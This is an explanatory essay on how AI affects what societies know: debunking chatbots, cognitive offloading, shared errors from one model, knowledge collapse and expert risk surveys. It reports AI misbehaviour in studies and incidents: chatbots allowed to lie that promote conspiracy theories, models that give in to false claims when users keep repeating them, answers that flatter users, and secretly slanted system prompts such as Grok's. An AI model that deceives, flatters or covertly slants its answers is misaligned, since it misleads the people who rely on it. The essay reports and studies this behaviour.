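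The famine also shows that a society can fail to use reliable information even when the public doesn't distrust anyone. Dictatorship itself threatens epistemic security, so distrust that helped bring a dictator to power could do much more harm afterwards than it did before.

A dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it was worldwide and practically permanent. A world dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year would have about a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting 500 years. If surveillance and automated weapons reduced that yearly chance to 0.1%, the dictatorship would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

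Even if distrust helped such a government to form, how long it lasted would depend mainly on whether it still needed soldiers, police and workers to cooperate. These groups have brought down many past dictatorships by refusing to obey.

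## Will relying on AI for answers help or harm shared knowledge?

People who distrust their government can still respond sensibly to an emergency if they have another way to find out what is true. More than a billion people now use AI, and many ask it about their health, the news or rumours. This everyday use could affect what a society knows more than anything propagandists do with AI.

In the quarantined city, a resident who doubts the health ministry might ask a chatbot whether the virus is real. A correct answer would make the quarantine more likely to work, but a wrong one could do more harm than the same mistake from a neighbour, because thousands of residents may get the same answer.

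### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can help comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The model GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about something unrelated.

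The conversations reduced belief by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect hadn't measurably shrunk two months later, which is surprising because more than half of AI's effect on opinions about policy wears off within a month. Perhaps people have little reason to believe a piece of evidence again once they learn it is wrong, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about policy.

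In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued a warning about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The detailed figures from the first experiment predate the correction, but the main finding looks sound. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced it in two independent experiments.

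Later trials support this. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to AI made them less confident in those claims, and the most convinced changed their minds the most. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar result. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment on nearly 1,000 people. The conversations reduced belief whether people thought they were talking to AI or to a human, so the arguments seem to matter more than any belief that machines are neutral.

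Most of these theories were old, so AI had plenty of evidence to use against them, but it would have much less in the first days of an epidemic. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations about two events that were still developing, and found that AI reduced belief in conspiracies even without extensive facts. It adds that the method might fail for other events, and that people should not be talked out of a conspiracy that turns out to be real. If the health ministry were hiding something, a chatbot that always defended the official account would make people less well informed.

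Reach is a problem here too, because most conspiracy theorists won't seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them. The conversations also worked best on people who already trusted AI and institutions, and those people are probably not the most likely to ignore a quarantine. But the conversations had some effect on almost everyone. Costello and colleagues estimated that belief fell by 7 to 14 points among people with minimal trust in AI.

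### The same method can spread conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers tested whether AI could do the opposite. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was allowed to lie. The researchers told the AI to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. It could substantially change beliefs in either direction, and it wasn't consistently more persuasive when arguing against the theory.

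Participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, and trusted AI more afterwards. This is a reason to doubt that the market will reward honest chatbots. A company that tunes its model for better user ratings could unintentionally make it more misleading.

Other results were more encouraging. A later correction undid the damage, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2, an advanced model, almost always refused to promote them. Participants' mock social media posts were much more accurate after they heard the case against a theory, while hearing the case for it made little difference. If people behave similarly on real platforms, the true beliefs they get from AI may spread further than the false ones.

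All this suggests that a chatbot's instructions largely determine whether it informs or misleads people. In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The chatbots in the British persuasion experiments were less accurate, probably because they had to argue for whichever side the researchers assigned, while the AI in the 2024 study argued against popular conspiracy theories and had plenty of true evidence to use.

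### Fact-checks and common ground

AI can reach more people by correcting falsehoods in public. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), David Rand says "debunkbots" are coming to X and Facebook. When one replies to a false post, other readers can see the correction without starting a conversation.

X began letting AI draft its Community Notes in 2025. These are short corrections that appear under a post only if users who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful. AI makes notes quicker to write, while people still decide whether to show them. Speed matters because a correction does little good once most readers have seen the post. But the ratings also take time, so faster drafting removes only part of the delay.

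The quality of AI fact-checking varies greatly. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The best model agreed in 0.08% of its responses and the worst in 12.3%. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same claim. A test that poses each question only once would miss this weakness, but a stubborn conspiracy theorist might find it quickly. The Brennan Center's audit found that chatbots are also worse at checking pictures than at checking claims.

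AI might also help people who disagree to find something they can all accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 5,734 participants in a study published in *Science* in 2024. British people in small groups each wrote down their opinion on a divisive issue. One AI model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the statement with the broadest predicted support, the group criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

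That is a modest advantage over people, so AI's main contribution would be its low cost. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members because they need trained staff, a venue and payments to participants. AI could summarise thousands of opinions cheaply, but they warn that its summaries often underrepresent minority views. A city trying to agree on a quarantine would especially need to include the minority who distrust the ministry. Agreeing on a paragraph in an experiment is also much easier than accepting weeks without work.

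### Accepting wrong answers

Several of the researchers behind the encouraging experiments are also worried. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) with 27 others, including Elizabeth Seger and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The paper describes three ways that AI could damage a society's knowledge: persuasion and manipulation, *cognitive offloading* (leaving mental work to a tool), and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. It argues that each is likely to make the others worse. It says that AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, but that this won't happen by default.

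*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the clearest experiments on offloading. The researchers gave 1,372 people versions of a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

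People using a chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt AI's answers with little scrutiny, even when they could have worked out better ones themselves.

These numbers also show why people use AI anyway. If a chatbot is right with probability *p*, the average change in score is 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above 37.5%. Even a chatbot that is wrong half the time would raise scores by 5 points, and one that is right 95% of the time would raise them by 23. The break-even point would be higher on questions that most people answer correctly alone, because they would have less to gain and more to lose. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave accept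 that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". It also reports that wrong answers were more likely to mislead people who saw AI as authoritative, and less likely to mislead people who did well on reasoning tests.

AI can also make people overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this happened even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. In an emergency, people who are confident in a wrong answer may be less likely to look for official advice than people who admit they don't know. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when it is badly wrong, but that giving them a way to check its answers can restore some scepticism.

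Few people regret that calculators took over long division, but *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) suggests why AI could be different. Earlier tools did part of the work but left people to interpret and check the results. A search engine lists sources that the user still has to compare. A chatbot searches, selects, combines and presents the information in one step, so users have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. The concern is reasonable, but experiments lasting a few minutes can't show whether people's judgement gets worse over years.

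### When everyone makes the same mistake

A society can become more vulnerable to error even as each person becomes better informed. Suppose 11 officials vote on whether a new virus spreads through the air. If each has a 90% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will almost never be wrong. If they all rely on the same AI model, which is right 95% of the time, each official is more accurate, but the whole group will be wrong 5% of the time.

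| How the officials decide | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90% | 0.03% |
| All ask the same model | 95% | 5% |
| Groups of 4, 4 and 3 ask three independent models | 95% | 0.7% |

Relying on one model makes a wrong decision about 170 times as likely. Using three models removes most of the added risk, but only if the models make different mistakes. They often make the same ones, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes "Bixonimania", an apparently invented disease that first appeared in papers by a researcher who didn't exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated it, and so did human researchers who had relied on AI.

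The table also overstates how well people do, because it treats their mistakes as independent. They never fully are, because officials read the same reports and talk to each other. Intelligence agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction without any influence from AI. AI could remove much of the independence that remains.

This could also happen in politics and the press. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* warns that as journalists, policymakers and citizens turn to the same systems, their work may converge on the same default views. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI already writes all or part of about 9% of American news articles. If a reader checks a chatbot's answer against a newspaper that used the same chatbot, the newspaper provides no independent check.

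AI could instead push people further apart. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* also cites research in which people using AI-powered search sought confirmation of their political views more than people using conventional search did, even when the underlying sources were balanced. Both effects could happen at once, with people sharing the same mistakes on subjects they know nothing about and getting answers that suit their own side on subjects they care about.

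### Who controls the answers

One company can change what millions of people read by editing a few lines of its chatbot's instructions. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) notes that most users rely on a few chatbots, so an update to one of them could shift beliefs across a whole population in the same direction. The researchers are most concerned about beliefs that people adopt because of an AI's answer, act on and then keep. The paper describes this process but doesn't measure how often it happens.

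On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary could get an answer about attacks on white farmers. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. It promised closer monitoring and published the prompts so outsiders could check them. But in July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

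Both failures were extremely easy to notice, which makes it less reassuring that people noticed them so quickly. If Grok had only left out some facts when people asked about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to realise. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, people whose chatbot had secret political instructions were only slightly more likely to suspect it of bias.

Outside testers have a better chance than individual users of detecting slanted answers. Suppose an AI's owner slants the answers to one question in 200. Someone who asks ten questions a week will get a slanted answer about once every 20 weeks, and is unlikely to see a pattern. Testers who ask 10,000 questions will get about 50 slanted answers. They still have to recognise the slant, though, and an owner who knows which accounts belong to the testers could give them honest answers.

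Newspaper and television owners can also slant the news, and many have. But their audience all see the same coverage, so rivals can criticise it. Chatbot conversations are private and differ from person to person, which makes bias harder to prove.

### When people stop contributing

Even perfectly honest AI could reduce what a society knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how this might happen. People need general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how much money they can afford to lose. When they study a problem, they usually learn some of both, and part of the general knowledge becomes available to everyone else.

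AI that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to study. Each person is better off accepting the advice, but nobody considers that their own studying would have added to the general knowledge other people use. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that general knowledge also makes further study more worthwhile, so as it shrinks, people study even less. If AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning, their model ends in "knowledge collapse", in which general knowledge eventually disappears even though the personal advice is still good.

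A simpler example shows the difference between a decline and a collapse. Suppose a programming forum holds 1,000 useful answers. Each year 10% of them go out of date, and members write 100 new ones. If AI halves the number of new answers to 50 a year, the forum shrinks until it levels off at 500 answers, when the 50 going out of date each year are matched by the 50 new ones. But if members write less as the forum becomes less useful, so that new answers always equal 5% of existing ones, the forum keeps shrinking by 5% a year and halves about every 14 years.

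There is some evidence that the first stage has begun. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has fallen because people ask AI instead. Wikipedia seems to have fewer readers and less new writing on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. These declines probably overstate the loss of knowledge, since many of the missing Stack Overflow questions would have repeated ones that somebody had already answered.

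The later stages are theoretical. In the model, people share knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems, but universities and companies also pay people to produce it, and others write for reputation or pleasure. AI can also contribute new knowledge, and has already helped scientists design proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for AI that generates some knowledge without human effort, a collapse is still possible but leaves some general knowledge behind. If AI became as good as people at producing all kinds of knowledge, their argument would no longer hold, though people would then depend entirely on AI to learn about its discoveries.

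*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models a related loop in which people who rely on AI write less varied text, developers train new models on that text, and those models become worse at taking in unfamiliar information. This could be dangerous in a novel emergency, when the most important information is also the least familiar. But developers can see when a new model performs worse than the last one and can change the training data, which should slow or stop the loop.

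### What decides the balance

For everyday questions with well-established answers, AI probably makes most people better informed. Its answers are usually right, and the break-even calculation suggests that people can gain even from a fairly unreliable chatbot. The evidence of benefits is stronger than the evidence of harm, since several experiments have found that AI can correct false beliefs, while the knowledge-collapse argument rests mainly on models. But the harms that matter most for catastrophe are rare shared errors and slow losses of expertise, and short experiments would miss both.

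Accuracy alone won't prevent these harms. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more accurate personal advice eventually makes society worse off. One remedy they analyse is to make that advice deliberately less precise so that people keep learning. This works in the model, but few governments would order a medical chatbot to give worse advice. Their other remedy, better ways of pooling the knowledge people produce, always helps in the model and seems much more practical. For instance, AI companies could pay the forums and newspapers whose work their models use.

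Having several independent models limits the damage that one owner or one error can do, and lets users compare answers. But AI companies also compete to please their users. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that commercial chatbots are mostly accurate but also try to validate their users, so it is unclear how firmly they will correct someone. If people choose the most agreeable chatbot, competition could make chatbots less accurate.

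Openness makes hidden bias harder to maintain. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that people should trust AI as a source only if it is demonstrably competent, others can check and refute its claims, and people can trace where its information came from. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to manage without AI. Google sells such AI products, so outsiders would need to verify that the products met these standards.

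An emergency would test all these conditions at once. Officials might not yet know how a virus spreads, early reports might be wrong, and millions of people might ask the same few chatbots what to do on the same evening.

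## How likely do experts think it is?

No past cases show how often AI or distrust leads to a worldwide catastrophe, so any probability estimate has to rely on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries on how much harm 24 types of AI risk might do by late 2030.

The researchers used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers then averaged the points for each level.

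On average, the experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that this falls to 7% with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The experts still gave increased inequality and worse employment an 11% chance with the same efforts, making it one of only five risks that stayed above 10%.

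### Which of the 24 risks is about trust?

The survey defined "false or misleading information" as errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice, so the 12.8% figure doesn't cover propaganda.

Two other categories are closer to the loss of trust. "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" is about personalised AI misinformation that leaves people seeing only what fits their beliefs, which weakens social cohesion and politics. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" covers propaganda, spying and censorship, so an expert's high score could reflect fear of fake news or of a police state.

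When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 21.6% included loss of consensus reality and 22.1% included large-scale disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so both information risks worried them more than most other risks did, although nearly four in five left each one out.

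The panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. This makes the lower figures hard to take literally, because someone who has to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last one just to avoid ruling anything out.

### What the panel counted as catastrophic

The survey described each level of harm in ten areas, four of which appear here:

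| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Incitement to violence that affects thousands |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Nationwide disinformation and unrest |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that can't be reversed | Civil wars, or people unable to tell what is true |

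An outcome had to reach the catastrophic level in only one area to count. A million deaths is a tenth of the lowest threshold researchers commonly use for a global catastrophe, and $100 billion is a hundredth of the $10 trillion some use for financial damage. The 12.8% therefore includes many outcomes in which no government would collapse.

The figure for inequality has the same problem. One panellist pointed out that 200 graphic designers who each lost a $50,000 job for a year would count as substantial harm, even if AI benefited society overall. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic on this scale, although many ordinary recessions have cost more.

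The levels may not match across areas either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths, yet it is at the same level as one million deaths. Because each expert gave one set of probabilities covering all ten areas, nobody can tell how much of the 12.8% refers to deaths, financial losses or the loss of democracy.

The experts' comments suggest that some of them also counted harm that AI didn't cause. One thought false information was already past the catastrophic threshold, because scams cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year. But that total includes scams that don't use AI, and the expert put the threshold at $20 billion, while the published scale put it at $100 billion. In another comment, on the loss of consensus reality, an expert made almost exactly the catastrophe claim, saying that societies need shared facts to coordinate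 against dangers to the whole species. The expert cited the costs of the war in Ukraine, trade disputes and disagreements over Covid-19, but these are costs of human conflict in general, and AI's share of them could be tiny.

Others on the panel were more sceptical. One argued that additional misinformation can do only limited harm, because people take in only so much information and television news already misleads many of them. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about elections.

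### What an average hides

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, so the average of 12.8% probably describes few of them well. The average would be the same if every expert had said 12.8%, or if 85 out of 100 had said 5% and the other 15 had said 57%. The interval around it, 8.9% to 18.1%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how far individual experts disagreed, or allow for the possibility that they were all wrong in the same direction.

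These estimates could be too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, either directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Only the 71 people who said they were experts on false information could rate that risk, and people tend to specialise in problems they think are important.

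The survey is also less independent of the arguments in this debate than it looks. Many of the paper's co-authors sat on the panel, including Ben Bucknall, who co-wrote the argument that AI makes existing dangers worse, and Stephan Lewandowsky, who has argued that social media causes polarisation. Two people can't move the average very far, but a survey of researchers partly reflects how widely they have accepted each other's arguments, so it shouldn't count as completely separate evidence for those arguments.

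The figures for different risks shouldn't be combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 10%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the figures up because the risks can overlap. For instance, AI propaganda that helped a dictator take power could count as disinformation, power centralisation and governance failure.

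### Why forecasters give much lower numbers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to estimate the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity. According to Saeri and colleagues, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01%, given by the superforecasters, to 0.35%.

These estimates are about 37 to 1,280 times lower than 12.8%, even though they cover every way AI might kill people. The threshold explains much of the gap, because 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. If a disaster became ten times less likely each time its death toll rose tenfold, a 12.8% chance of one million deaths would imply a 1.3% chance of 10 million and a 0.016% chance of 800 million. The last figure is within the tournament's range, so the two groups might not disagree very much. But real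 disasters may not follow this rule, and the 1.3% is too high if much of the 12.8% reflected financial losses rather than deaths.

Thresholds can't explain all of the difference between estimates, because superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than AI experts when both answered the same question. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be less accurate than forecasters with good track records, and say that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They defend using domain experts by arguing that comparing 24 technical risks requires specialist knowledge.

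Neither group has a track record of forecasting disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, so the superforecasters' success with elections and wars is only moderately reassuring. Most participants in the tournament also thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so that July. Underestimating AI's progress in mathematics doesn't prove that they were wrong about deaths, but it is a reason not to treat 0.01% as a precise estimate.

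Saeri and colleagues say that their results are within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of estimates on forecasting websites. They cite a question on one of these sites, Metaculus, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support because even an estimate of 1.3% would count as agreeing with 12.8%, and 1,000 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

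### What a ranking can show

The *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a larger survey by the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. In August and September 2025, the Forum questioned over 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations. Misinformation and disinformation came second among the risks for the next two years, and societal polarisation came third.

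These positions rank the risks against each other and aren't probabilities. Someone who sees a 2% chance of a severe misinformation crisis and a 1% chance of each other risk on the list would rank misinformation first, and so would someone who puts those chances at 60% and 50%. A risk can also rise in the ranking because people have become less worried about something else.

The ranking also depends on the question. When respondents had to choose the one risk out of 33 most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, misinformation came only fifth. The World Economic Forum reports that 7% of them, or about 90 people, chose it, compared with 18% for economic confrontation between countries and 14% for war. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 3%.

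These answers cover misinformation from any source, and the survey lists AI as a separate risk. Dawn's *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026* reports that "adverse outcomes" of AI ranked 30th for the next two years but fifth for the next ten. Respondents therefore seem to think misinformation is urgent and AI's worst effects will come later. Some may have had AI in mind when they rated misinformation, but the survey doesn't distinguish them from people who were thinking of politicians or television.

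People who write about the survey often overstate its findings. After misinformation topped the previous year's list of two-year risks, Pearls and Irritations' *Lies, damned lies and catastrophic risks* described lies as "the primary risk facing humanity". A ranking is better evidence of what leaders are paying attention to than of how large each risk is. Their attention can matter because governments are more likely to fund protection against dangers their advisers already fear. That money could be wasted if those fears come mostly from news coverage.

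### Different questions about the same evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews published research instead of collecting probability estimates. An international group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with technical feedback from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It finds that AI can measurably change people's beliefs in experiments, but that there is little evidence so far of AI manipulating people on a large scale. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report classes influence and manipulation as malicious use, separately from the broader harms of widespread AI.

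This conclusion is compatible with the Delphi figures, because it is about what has happened so far, while the panel was guessing what will happen by 2030. A researcher could believe both that AI propaganda has done little so far and that it has a one in eight chance of becoming very harmful by then.

Experts on AI and experts on media effects disagree mostly because they ask different questions. Media researchers usually ask how much a message changed people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it, while AI risk researchers usually ask how bad things could get, including with systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher from each group could believe there is a 95% chance that AI's effects on trust will stay small and a 5% chance that they will become disastrous. If the media researcher reported that the effects are probably small and the AI researcher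 reported a 5% risk of disaster, a newspaper could easily present them as opponents.

They also count harm differently. One member of the Delphi panel asked whether the survey meant total harm or the difference between a world with AI and one without it. Media researchers would nearly always want the second. If false stories lead 100,000 people to refuse a vaccine, but 90,000 of them would have refused anyway, the stories caused 10,000 refusals. An expert who counts all 100,000 will estimate ten times as much harm.

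Some of the disagreement is real, mostly about how long past evidence stays useful. Media researchers have seen many panics about new technology turn out to be exaggerated, and they expect people's limited attention to protect them again. AI researchers have seen systems improve faster than most people predicted, so they put less weight on experiments with older models. Each field also attracts people who find its usual conclusions convincing. The media researchers' argument is weaker for chatbots that people already consult every day, because there is much less history to learn from.

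Surveys could test how much of the disagreement is real by asking both groups the same question, such as how likely AI-driven distrust is to cause at least 10 million more deaths by a given date than if AI had stopped improving. Existing surveys haven't done this. *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence* also used a Delphi method, but it asked disinformation specialists which countermeasures work and what stands in the way, so its results can't confirm or contradict the 12.8%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that researchers who disagree could also work together to find out why. An earlier project of this kind, on whether AI threatens humanity as a whole, barely narrowed the gap between the two sides, even after weeks of discussion.
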